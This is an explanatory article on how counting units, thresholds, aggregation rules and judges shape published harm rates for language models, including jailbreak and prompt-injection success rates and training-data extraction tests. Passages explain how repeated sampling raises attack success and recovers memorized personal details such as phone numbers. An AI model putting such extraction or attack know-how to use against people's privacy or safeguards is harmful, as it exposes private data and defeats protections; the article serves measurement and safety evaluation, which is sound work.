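# How the counting unit and the threshold change the harm rates reported for AI models

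## What a harm rate counts

A harm rate is the share of counted units, usually a language model's answers, that meet a stated criterion for harm. The harm may be a copied page of a novel, an insult, or working instructions for a crime. Developers publish harm rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Chat products usually pick the token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a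 full answer on the next.

Harm rates for the same model and the same requests can differ greatly depending on how harmful answers are counted. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Its greedy answers were harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests.

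### Five choices

Computing a harm rate requires choosing a counting unit, a criterion of harm, a threshold, a number of attempts and a way to combine them, and a set of prompts.

The counting unit is what the denominator counts, which may be tokens, characters, passages, answers, requests, conversations or users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 reports child-safety results in two units. It rates 99.90% of answers to single requests as harmless, and 84% of whole conversations as passes, meaning that the model behaved appropriately throughout. The unit explains only part of that gap, because the simulated users in the conversations also push the model step by step towards harm.

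The criterion is what a judge, which can be a person, keyword list, classifier or language model, checks for when labeling an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and computed the attack success rate, the share of requests that produced an answer judged harmful. The rate was 96.0% when a keyword list counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, and 2.7% when a language model rated whether the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the attacked models, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English, with no refusal and no help with the crime.

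Many judges return a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, the value from which an answer counts as harmful. StrongREJECT, a public test built from harmful requests, gives a refusal 0 and any other answer (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues would count this answer as harmful because their threshold is anything above 0.5. Angell and colleagues, who use another judge from the same test, count only scores of 0.75 or higher, so a score of 0.625 would not count as harmful under their threshold.

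A tester who tries each prompt several times also needs an aggregation, a rule that combines the results for that prompt into one, such as the mean, the maximum or "at least one". Anthropic reports two aggregations for prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the model reads while working for a user. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) had at least one success.

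A harm rate also depends on the prompts. Test sets usually lean towards difficult cases, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same limit applies to *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), for which trained annotators wrote prompts to cover four categories and four levels of severity.

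Prompts can also be too mild. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it is harmless but still raises a model's harm rate.

Even with a sound set of prompts, a tester has to decide whether the result describes only those prompts or similar ones too. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to harm. A claim about the wider population needs a larger margin of error because the test could have used other prompts, so two models may differ clearly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

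### The same two models, counted by answer and by token

Suppose model A writes 100 answers of 50 tokens each, and 4 of them contain one harmful passage of 10 tokens. Model B writes 100 answers of 500 tokens each, and 10 of them contain one such passage.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens in all | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Answers with a harmful passage | 4 | 10 |
| Harmful tokens | 40 | 100 |
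| Harm rate per answer | 4% | 10% |
| Harm rate per token | 0.8% | 0.2% |

B's harm rate is two and a half times A's when counted per answer, but A's is four times B's when counted per token. The rate per token equals the rate per answer multiplied by the length of the harmful passage and divided by the length of the answer: 4% × 10/50 = 0.8% for A, and 10% × 10/500 = 0.2% for B. The order reverses because B's answers are ten times as long as A's, while its harmful answers are only two and a half times as common. This is a special case of a condition that also applies to other units.

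Which rate matters depends on what people keep the same when they switch models. Someone who asks 100 questions gets 4 harmful passages from A and 10 from B. Someone who needs 5,000 tokens of text, however many answers that takes, gets 4 from A and on average 1 from B.

A developer could also manipulate each rate. Training the model to write twice as much harmless text around the same harmful passages would halve the rate per token. Splitting long answers into short ones would lower the rate per answer. If B's 50,000 tokens were split into 1,000 answers of 50 tokens, with the ten harmful passages left whole, its rate would be 1% instead of 10%.

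### At least one harmful result in n tries

Let p be the chance that one answer to a given prompt is harmful. The chance that it is harmless is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chances multiply, so n answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. (A related product, taken over the tokens of one passage, governs how often a model reproduces long texts.) The chance of at least one harmful answer is what remains:

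1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 59.5%. Nguyen and colleagues use these numbers to show that a rate can rise from 1% to about 60% without any change in the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With 392 attempts, the rate reaches 98%.

The formula gives the probability of at least one harmful answer, which is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful answers, np. At 90 tries, np is 0.9. If a model gets a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the developer should expect an average of one harmful answer a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote and treat the two quantities as equal, which is a fair approximation only when np is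 well below 1.

Treating tries as independent, with the same p each time, is a strong assumption. It fails under greedy decoding, where repeating a prompt produces the same answer every time. It also fails when an attacker reads each refusal and rewords the request, since p then changes from try to try.

The most common problem is that p differs between prompts. If nine out of ten prompts never produce a harmful answer and the tenth does so 10% of the time, the average p is 1%, as before. But after 90 tries per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer is about 10%, because the other nine never produce one. For a given average p, variation between prompts always lowers this share, since the curve 1 − (1 − p)^n rises steeply at first and then flattens.

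Anthropic's coding test has the same pattern. If every scenario had carried the average 9.26% chance of a successful attempt, the probability that 200 independent attempts would all fail in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion, yet they all failed in 9 of the 40 scenarios. In a smaller test, in which the model operated a computer through its screen, 5 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If those five successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about four scenarios.

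The average chance of success per try is not enough to predict the result of repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave two older Llama 2 models 100 harmful prompts under 49 decoding settings, with 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The share of single answers that counted as successes stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of token is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, which can still produce at least one success in 49 tries.

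Over very many tries, changes in the average success rate depend mostly on the prompts with tiny chances of success. For a single prompt, the probability of having had no success yet shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, across a set of benchmark problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power of n, n^−b, if and only if the density of single-try success rates near zero follows a power law with exponent b − 1. This means that when enough prompts have a very low chance of success, some of them keep succeeding for the first time long after the easy prompts have all succeeded.

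### Exposure, risk, prospects and volume

Exposure is the share of what people see that is harmful. Facebook (2019) defines "prevalence" this way and measures it by sampling views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. The company compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The nearest equivalent for a language model is the harm rate per token or per answer, with each token or answer weighted by how many people read it.

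A user's risk is the chance that one person gets at least one harmful answer over a period such as a week. The unit is the user, and the rate grows with use. If each answer independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, someone who gets 20 answers a week has a weekly risk of about 2%. Figures from OpenAI show how much rates per user and per message can differ, though they describe what users write rather than harm done by the model. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in around 0.01% of messages, but in the messages of around 0.07% of the users active in a given week.

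An adversary needs to succeed only once and can discard the failures. The natural unit is therefore the request or scenario, which counts as a success for the adversary if at least one of n attempts works, where n is the number of attempts the adversary could realistically make. That number is often disputed. Anthropic calls its 200 attempts per scenario deliberately permissive, since a real attacker usually cannot practise on the target and risks detection with every attempt.

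The volume of harmful text is a count, and it grows with traffic even if every rate stays the same. In the example above, B writes 100 harmful tokens and A writes 40, although B's rate per token is lower. Small tests are most misleading about volume. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can give only safe responses in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

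### Changing the quantity and mismeasuring it

When two harm rates disagree, either they estimate different quantities or at least one of them is a bad estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first case with a clinical trial. If researchers compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, both numbers may be accurate, but the comparison doesn't show which drug is better, and adding more patients wouldn't change that.

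They find this fault in an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. That study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it picked the best of 392 answers per request for its own method and used only one for the rival. The 58-point gap may reflect a better method or only the extra answers.

Mismeasurement is a separate problem, often caused by the judge. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then, on average, tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures fit a judge with t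 = 76% and f = 16% on one system and t = 90% and f = 30% on the other. The measured rates differ because the judge's errors are mostly missed harmful answers on the first system and mostly wrongly flagged harmless answers on the second.

Repeated tries increase the effect of such errors on the harm rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and each request is tried 90 times, the judge will flag at least one answer for about 60% of requests, even if the model never writes anything harmful.

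Both faults appear in Anthropic's own figures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the coding attacks succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) switched on. The September card gives 2.68% for the same model and setting. Anthropic had by then begun counting the responses a customer would receive, some of which come from an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to it. Opus 4.8 supplied 57% of the valid responses in the Opus 5 test, and its own rate in July was 7.03%. Most of the rise therefore probably comes from measuring the robustness of a product that contains two models instead of the robustness of Opus 5 alone.

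Claude Sonnet 5 passed no requests on in that test, but one of its rates also changed. Gray Swan, the firm that supplied the attacker, had found that runs labelled "without thinking" were using thinking. After the setting was corrected, Sonnet 5's rate without thinking fell from 0.29% to 0.15%, while its rate with thinking stayed at about 0.3%. Both months' figures were meant to measure the same thing, but the July estimate was wrong. Some of the difference may still be chance, because so few attacks succeeded.

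## Memorized passages: how length sets the rate

Language models can reproduce parts of their training text word for word. Copying a page of a novel may infringe copyright, and copying an email may expose someone's phone number. Testers usually measure such copying by discoverable extraction, in which they give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it writes the rest. When they release a model, many developers report how often it does this. The rate depends heavily on how much text the tester supplies and how much the model has to reproduce.

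### The standard test

The test has four steps:

1. Take a passage from the training data and split it into a prefix and a suffix.
2. Give the model the prefix as its prompt.
3. Let the model continue by greedy decoding, always writing the most probable next token, until its output is as long as the suffix.
4. Count a success if the output is a verbatim match, with every token the same as in the suffix.

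The counting unit is the passage, and the threshold is the length of the suffix that the model must reproduce exactly. The harm rate is the share of passages for which it does so. A model that gets 49 tokens right and the 50th wrong fails a 50-token test.

One wrong token can decide whether a passage counts as memorized. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave a 50-token prefix to the research model Pythia 12B. The first 36 tokens of its output matched the 50-token suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked another, and the output diverged from the original. With the correct 37th token, greedy decoding would have produced the rest of the suffix. A tester using a 32-token suffix would have counted the passage as memorized. When the model instead picked at random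 from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50, so someone who asked several times could well have obtained the passage.

Exact matching also rejects copies with trivial differences, and allowing a few edits doesn't fully solve this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found clearly memorized passages that exceeded a five-edit limit only because of differences in punctuation and formatting.

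### The 50-token convention

The 50-token suffix goes back to *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022). Fifty tokens of their data averaged 127 characters or 25 words, which they describe as well over the length of a typical English sentence. (A limit of 50 characters, which some studies of ordinary use apply, would be about 20 tokens.)

The researchers mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, the largest of which has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. Few passages in the Pile occur hundreds of times, and a random sample would have contained almost none of them, so the researchers drew 1,000 passages for each of many levels of repetition, up to about 900 copies. They did this for each total length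 up to 500 tokens. The last 50 tokens of each passage were the suffix, and the rest were the prefix.

At the same threshold, the largest model reproduced 33% of the suffixes when given a 50-token prefix and 65% when given a 450-token prefix. A tester could therefore nearly double the rate just by supplying more text.

The measured effect came from the length of the prefix, not from longer passages being easier to memorize. Carlini and colleagues checked this by testing passages of different total lengths, all with the same number of copies, at the same prefix lengths. The results were nearly identical across passage lengths.

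Not all of the increase comes from memory. As a control, the researchers gave the same kind of test to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text. It completed about 6% of the passages in the repetition-heavy sample, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. In a random sample of the Pile, GPT-2 was nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prefixes as with 50-token ones. A longer prefix helps a model continue text it hasn't memorized, just as someone who has read most of a numbered list can continue it without having seen it before.

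The choice of passages mattered even more than the length of the prefix. In the random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced only 7% of the suffixes, even with 950-token prefixes. The researchers say that the absolute level in the repetition-heavy sample is not particularly important. From the random sample, they estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from their largest model but not from GPT-2. The models are small and old by today's standards, but later studies continued to use the test.

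The appropriate prefix length depends on the purpose. An outsider trying to extract a secret will rarely have the exact 450 tokens that precede it, so a rate measured with long prefixes overstates the outsider's chances of extracting it. A developer checking what a model has memorized has the training text and can use long prefixes, while a short prefix would leave much of the memorized material undetected.

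### Why longer suffixes lower the rate

A model writes a suffix one token at a time, so the extraction probability, the chance that one sampled answer reproduces the whole suffix, is a product:

P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

Here k is the length of the suffix, and each p is the probability of the correct token given the prefix and the correct tokens before it. If every p is 90%, the product is 0.9^k, so doubling the length from 50 tokens to 100 squares the probability, which falls from about 0.5% to about 0.003%.

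| Suffix length | 90% per token | 99% per token | 99.9% per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 20.6% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| 32 tokens | 3.4% | 72.5% | 96.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 tokens | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 500 tokens | practically 0 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

With a short suffix, many of the passages counted as memorized are ones that the model reproduces only fairly accurately. Lengthening the suffix excludes many of these but few of the passages that the model reproduces almost perfectly, so the latter make up most of what remains.

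If the correct token has a 90% probability at every step, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, because no other token can be more probable. The standard test therefore always counts the passage as a success, although its extraction probability at 50 tokens is only 0.5% when tokens are sampled.

The greedy rate still falls with length, because the model's top-ranked token may be wrong at each extra position. With the same prefix, a passage that fails within 50 tokens also fails at 100. If a tenth of the remaining passages failed at each token, the share left after k tokens would be 0.9^k, as before. In practice the losses should slow down, since poorly memorized passages tend to fail early. Doubling the suffix length should then reduce the rate by less than squaring the rate would.

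For the same reason, an average probability per token is a poor guide to the rate. *Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that multilingual models assigned to the true continuations of training passages. With the longest prefixes, mGPT-1.3B gave 15-token suffixes an average log-probability of −31.1. If the logarithms are natural, that corresponds to about 13% per token, and the model would reproduce a suffix with exactly that value about once in 32 trillion randomly sampled answers. Yet under greedy decoding it reproduced 0.32% of the suffixes exactly, probably because it predicts a small minority of passages far better than the rest.

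### Other lengths and their results

The developers of Pythia used 32 tokens for both prefix and suffix, while Hayes and colleagues tested the same family of models with 50 for each. Luo and colleagues used 15-token suffixes after prefixes of 35, 85 or 135 tokens. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages into the training text a known number of times, then gave the trained models 50 tokens and compared the next 100. The developers of Apertus, two open Swiss models from 2025, also inserted passages, which they took from Project Gutenberg's public-domain books. They tested 500-token suffixes after prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens.

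| Test | Prefix | Suffix | Passages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 6B model | 50 and 450 | 50 | Pile, many repeated | 33% and 65% exact |
| Carlini and colleagues, 6B model | 950 | 50 | Pile, random | 7% exact |
| Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 12B | 50 | 50 | Enron emails | 0.76%, 1.3% and 3.07% exact |
| Luo and colleagues, three mGPT models | 35 to 135 | 15 | Filtered multilingual web text | 0.22% to 1.56% exact |
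| Wei and colleagues, 8B model | 50 | 100 | Inserted Wikipedia passages | Exact matches noticeable from 16 copies |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | 50 to 5,000 | 500 | Inserted book passages | Mean ROUGE-L about 0.18 |

Very few of these results can be compared across rows. The 33% and the 3.07% come from tests with the same two lengths, the same decoding and the same collection, since the Enron emails are part of the Pile. The second model is twice the size of the first, and larger models in a family usually memorize more, yet its rate is about a tenth as high. The most likely reason is that the first model's sample was full of heavily repeated text and the second's consisted of emails, although the models also differ in other ways.

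The multilingual study has some of the lowest rates even though its suffix is the shortest, which by itself should raise them. Luo and colleagues had removed web addresses, repeated strings and long runs of digits from their passages, and such text is especially easy for a model to reproduce. They also tested different models, so these numbers can't establish how much the shorter suffix raised the rate.

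In the *Hubble* row, the result depends on how strict the measure is. Wei and colleagues also measured loss, which averages the negative logarithms of the token probabilities instead of requiring every token to be right. On Wikipedia passages, the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens differed significantly after 4 copies, while exact matches over 100 tokens differed only from 16 copies. Someone relying on exact matches would conclude that passages with 4 copies had left no trace in the model.

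The Apertus result is a ROUGE-L score of about 0.18, not a rate of 18%. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the original. The shared tokens need not be adjacent, and unrelated texts share many common words, so the Apertus models also scored about 0.18 on books they had never seen.

A long suffix doesn't guarantee a low score. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most 500-token suffixes it had seen 128 times, given prefixes of only 50 tokens. Models trained with Goldfish Loss, a training method that skips a small share of the tokens in a text, stayed below 0.4. Apertus uses this method too, so its low scores are probably due more to its training than to the length of the test.

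The safest comparisons are between models tested on the same passages with the same prefix and suffix lengths, such as the three Pythia models. Even then, how the models rank may depend on the lengths chosen.

### When the order of models changes

Luo and colleagues report results for three models at each prefix length. The suffix is always 15 tokens, and both measures are in percent.

| Model | Exact match, prefix 35 | 85 | 135 | ROUGE-L, prefix 35 | 85 | 135 |
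|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| mGPT-13B | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 |

Changing only the prefix length can reverse which of two models copies more often. With the shortest prefix, mGPT-1.3B copies more often than mGPT-101, at 0.31% versus 0.22%. With an 85-token prefix, mGPT-101 copies more often, at 0.42% versus 0.29%, and the gap grows at 135 tokens. The differences are small in absolute terms, but with 50,000 passages for most languages, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

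The choice of measure also reverses which model appears to copy more. By exact match, mGPT-13B copies about three to five times as often as mGPT-101, but its ROUGE-L is lower at every prefix length. An exact match scores 100 on ROUGE-L, so with the longest prefix, exact matches contribute at most 1.56 of mGPT-13B's 8.4 points and at most 0.56 of mGPT-101's 10.1 points. The rest comes from partial overlap with passages that the models did not fully reproduce. Much of that overlap may be ordinary word guessing, so average ROUGE-L is a weak basis here for deciding which model copies more.

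These reversals don't show which model is more prone to memorize. The two larger models were trained on a more balanced and more filtered version of the web text, which may have lacked some of the test passages. If the models also divide text into tokens differently, 15 tokens may cover more text for one than for another. The study also includes the mT5 family, but these models fill in blanks using the text on both sides, so their rates shouldn't be ranked with the others.

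Different measures of memorization often agree. *Memorization* (2025) compared how closely Llama 3 models reproduced books, using ROUGE-L and two other measures, one of shared tokens in any order and one of shared short phrases. On all three, Llama 3 70B showed the most memorization, especially of older and popular books, and Llama 3.1 70B generally showed less.

### Reporting the longest copied stretch

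A tester can avoid choosing a single threshold by recording the length of each match. *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) defines matching length as how much of the output matches the training text before the first deviation. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure, capped at a maximum length. In the Pythia example above, the matching length is 36.

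For a fixed prefix, the rate for a suffix of k tokens is the share of passages whose matching length is at least k. Publishing the full distribution of matching lengths therefore lets readers calculate the rate for any suffix length up to the longest one tested.

The distribution of copied lengths also shows whether two models would switch rank if the suffix length changed. Suppose that, out of 100 passages, model C copies 40 tokens from each of 10, model D copies 200 tokens from each of 4, and neither copies more than 10 tokens from any of the others. With a 32-token suffix, C's rate is 10% and D's is 4%. With a 50-token suffix, C's rate falls to zero and D's stays at 4%. An average would not show this reversal, so the full distribution is worth reporting.

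Matching length stops counting at the first error, even if the model copies the next 300 tokens perfectly. The longest common substring, meaning the longest unbroken run that appears anywhere in both texts, would catch those 300 tokens. But chance matches are more likely in longer outputs, so testers have to state how much text they compared. Dividing by that length can also mislead, because a copied run of 50 tokens scores 1 in a 50-token test and 0.1 in a 500-token test.

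When the larger Apertus model continued 500-token prefixes with greedy decoding, the longest run of tokens matching the original text averaged about 5 for unseen books and 6 or 7 for passages the model had seen 128 times. Testing a shorter suffix would therefore have revealed little more copying in the typical passage. The ROUGE-L score couldn't have shown this, because it counts tokens that appear in the same order even when they aren't consecutive. Even a score of 0.18 means that about 90 of the 500 tokens match in this way.

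### Short and long thresholds

The main argument for a short threshold is privacy. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, consider it vital to limit the memorization of personal data, and a phone number or date of birth is only a few tokens long. If a model reproduces a phone number but gets the next sentence wrong, a 50-token test can miss the memorized number. When Hayes and colleagues studied phone numbers, they made the number the suffix the model had to reproduce.

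Wei and colleagues inserted invented biographies into training data, with details such as a university, an email address and a random identification code. When an attacker already had most of a biography, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens produced the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. The model also memorized some kinds of detail better than others, so whether it reproduces a whole biography is a poor test of whether any one fact in it is safe.

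The argument for a long threshold is that short matches often happen without memorization. Even at 50 tokens, GPT-2 completed 6% of the passages in the repetition-heavy sample, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Such matches become more common when there are fewer tokens to get right. Personal details can also be matched without memorization, since models that had never seen the invented biographies could still guess some people's nationality from their names.

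How often a model reproduces a text by chance depends on the kind of text as well as its length. Hayes and colleagues tested a Pythia model on emails from outside its training data and found almost no 50-token matches, even with tens of thousands of random answers per email. Reproducing a random eight-digit number is strong evidence of memorization even though the number is short, because a model not trained on it would produce it about once in 100 million tries.

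The number of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how surprising a match would be. For personal data, it makes more sense to use the detail itself as the suffix, however short, and to run the same test on a model that wasn't trained on it. If that model does equally well, as it might with nationalities, the match is not evidence of memorization. For prose, a longer suffix is usually better, because a 15-token match may be a stock phrase that is neither private nor anyone's property.

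## Exact and near-exact copying: OLMo 2 on Wikipedia

A tester who fixes the prefix and suffix at 50 tokens each still has to decide how many tries the model gets and how closely its output must match the original. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* measured how much these two choices matter for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data, so the researchers knew which passages the models had seen.

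They took 10,000 Wikipedia articles from the training data and split the first 100 tokens of each into a prefix and a suffix. As a control, they did the same with 5,000 articles created after the training data ended in December 2023. The largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Decoding | Match required | Training passages | Control passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one try | Exact | 0.61% | 0.02% |
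| Sampling | Exact | 1.42% | 0.04% |
| Greedy, one try | Up to five token edits | 1.62% | 0.06% |
| Sampling | Up to five token edits | 2.57% | 0.10% |

In the sampling rows, a passage counts if one randomly sampled answer has at least a 0.1% chance of matching. Every row uses the same model and passages, but the highest rate is more than four times the lowest.

The sampling rates are lower bounds. For exact matches, the researchers could also calculate the rate directly, which raised the estimate from 1.42% to 1.61%. The strictest test finds 61 of the 10,000 passages. Switching to sampling adds 100 passages, allowing edits adds 101, and doing both adds at least 196. A tester who relaxes only one of the two requirements therefore misses many passages.

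### Many tries instead of one

Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so it can't show what a user might get by asking again. To account for repeated attempts, Hayes and colleagues proposed calling a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that at least one of n independently sampled answers includes the exact suffix is p or higher.

Let p_z be the extraction probability of the passage. The formula for repeated tries then gives the condition 1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p. Solving for the number of tries gives:

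n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

The Pythia passage that greedy decoding missed at the 37th token had an extraction probability of 16.2%. Someone sampling answers would need about six tries on average to get it. Four tries give a better-than-even chance and 14 give a 90% chance.

The tester can measure p_z without sampling by feeding the model the prefix together with the true suffix and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. This requires one pass through the model, so it takes no more compute than the greedy test.

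Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A stock phrase may be harmless even if the model outputs it every time, but a thief needs the correct credit card number only once, because he can check each guess elsewhere. A developer who limits how often users can query the model can use that limit to choose n.

Choosing the 0.1% threshold in the OLMo 2 test also means choosing how many tries a passage can take to appear. A passage exactly at the threshold has an even chance of appearing within 693 tries and a 95% chance within 2,995, so the 1.61% figure is far from the rate a user would see by asking once about each passage.

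The 0.1% threshold is also strict because a 50-token suffix reaches it only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. A passage whose correct tokens each had a probability of 80% would pass the greedy test but fall below this threshold.

Whether the greedy rate is too high or too low depends on how many times the user tries. On Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B had a greedy rate of 1.3%. Hayes and colleagues found that if a passage counts only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing at least once, the sampling rate takes more than 17 tries to reach 1.3%. If the required chance is 99.9%, it takes more than 169. With unlimited tries, the rate rises to 9.04%, about seven times the greedy rate. It goes no higher because they sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a suffix containing a token outside those 40 can never appear.

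Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also reverse a ranking. Pythia 1B had a higher rate on the emails under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same collection. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries when both models had to meet the same p. This is probably because GPT-Neo often ranks the correct token a close second in more of the passages, and greedy decoding counts those passages as failures.

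### Allowing a few edits

A near-verbatim test needs a measure of how far an answer is from the original. Three are common:

- **Hamming distance** is the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different tokens.
- **Levenshtein distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The OLMo 2 test uses this measure, with a limit of five edits.
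- **BLEU** is a score from 0 to 1, originally for machine translation. It combines the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the answer that also occur in the original, and lowers the score if the answer is too short.

Suppose a model copies a suffix perfectly but adds one extra token at the start. Every later token moves one place, so the Hamming distance may be close to 50. The Levenshtein distance is only 2, one edit for the extra token and one for the token that it pushed off the end.

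The usual BLEU cut-off comes from Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), who counted an answer as memorized if it scored above 0.75 in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. A 25-word suffix with two widely spaced word changes scores about 0.77, and one with three scores about 0.65. The researchers chose 0.75 by looking at examples, and they warn that it may both overcount and undercount memorization. In their tests of GPT-Neo models, this cut-off identified up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching did.

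Levenshtein distance and BLEU mostly agree. Among 6,152 overlapping passages from *Winnie the Pooh*, Llama 2 70B reproduced 895 within five edits and 1,012 by the BLEU criterion, with 889 meeting both. The 123 passages that met only the BLEU criterion differed from the original mainly in line breaks and punctuation. The six that met only the edit limit had small changes to made-up words and similar details, which broke up too many four-word runs for BLEU. The researchers read the passages that met only one criterion and judged them all to be real copies, so each measure had missed some.

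An exact test can also miss a copy because of an error in the training text. In the training copy of *The Great Gatsby*, one passage has the typo "whe" for "when". Under the researchers' sampling method, Llama 2 70B had no chance of exactly reproducing the 50-token suffix that contains the typo. It had a 63% chance of writing the suffix with the typo corrected, and at least an 86% chance of writing some version within five edits.

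### A lower bound from beam search

The chance of a near-copy is the sum of the chances of all the answers within the edit limit. There are too many to check one by one, since with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. The tester could instead sample answers and count the near-copies, but a reliable estimate around the 0.1% threshold would need about 100,000 answers per passage.

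The researchers used beam search instead, which follows several promising continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 continuations with the highest total probability.
3. Extend each of these with its own 40 most probable tokens, keep the best 20 of the resulting 800, and repeat.
4. At the 50th token, keep all 800.
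5. Discard those more than five edits from the true suffix and add up the probabilities of the rest.

Each remaining continuation is a different answer with a known probability, so the sum of these probabilities can't exceed the true chance of a near-copy. The sum may be lower because the search may have dropped other near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 answers.

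The method works because a memorized suffix must mostly follow the model's most likely token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most 50%, so ten of them would bring the suffix's probability below the 0.1% threshold. A 50-token suffix above the threshold can therefore contain at most nine such tokens, and beam search concentrates on suffixes like these.

For one *Gatsby* passage, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of generating the exact suffix. Beam search found near-copies with a combined probability of 71.6%, so the exact test captured at most a fifth of the risk of near-exact copying.

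For OLMo 2, the search missed 19 of the 161 passages that the direct calculation had identified as exact matches, so the true near-verbatim rate is probably somewhat above 2.57%.

### Coincidence and controls

Looser tests could count coincidences as copying. A model that writes fluent encyclopedia prose might sometimes match a sentence it has never seen, especially when the test allows five edits and the model gets thousands of tries.

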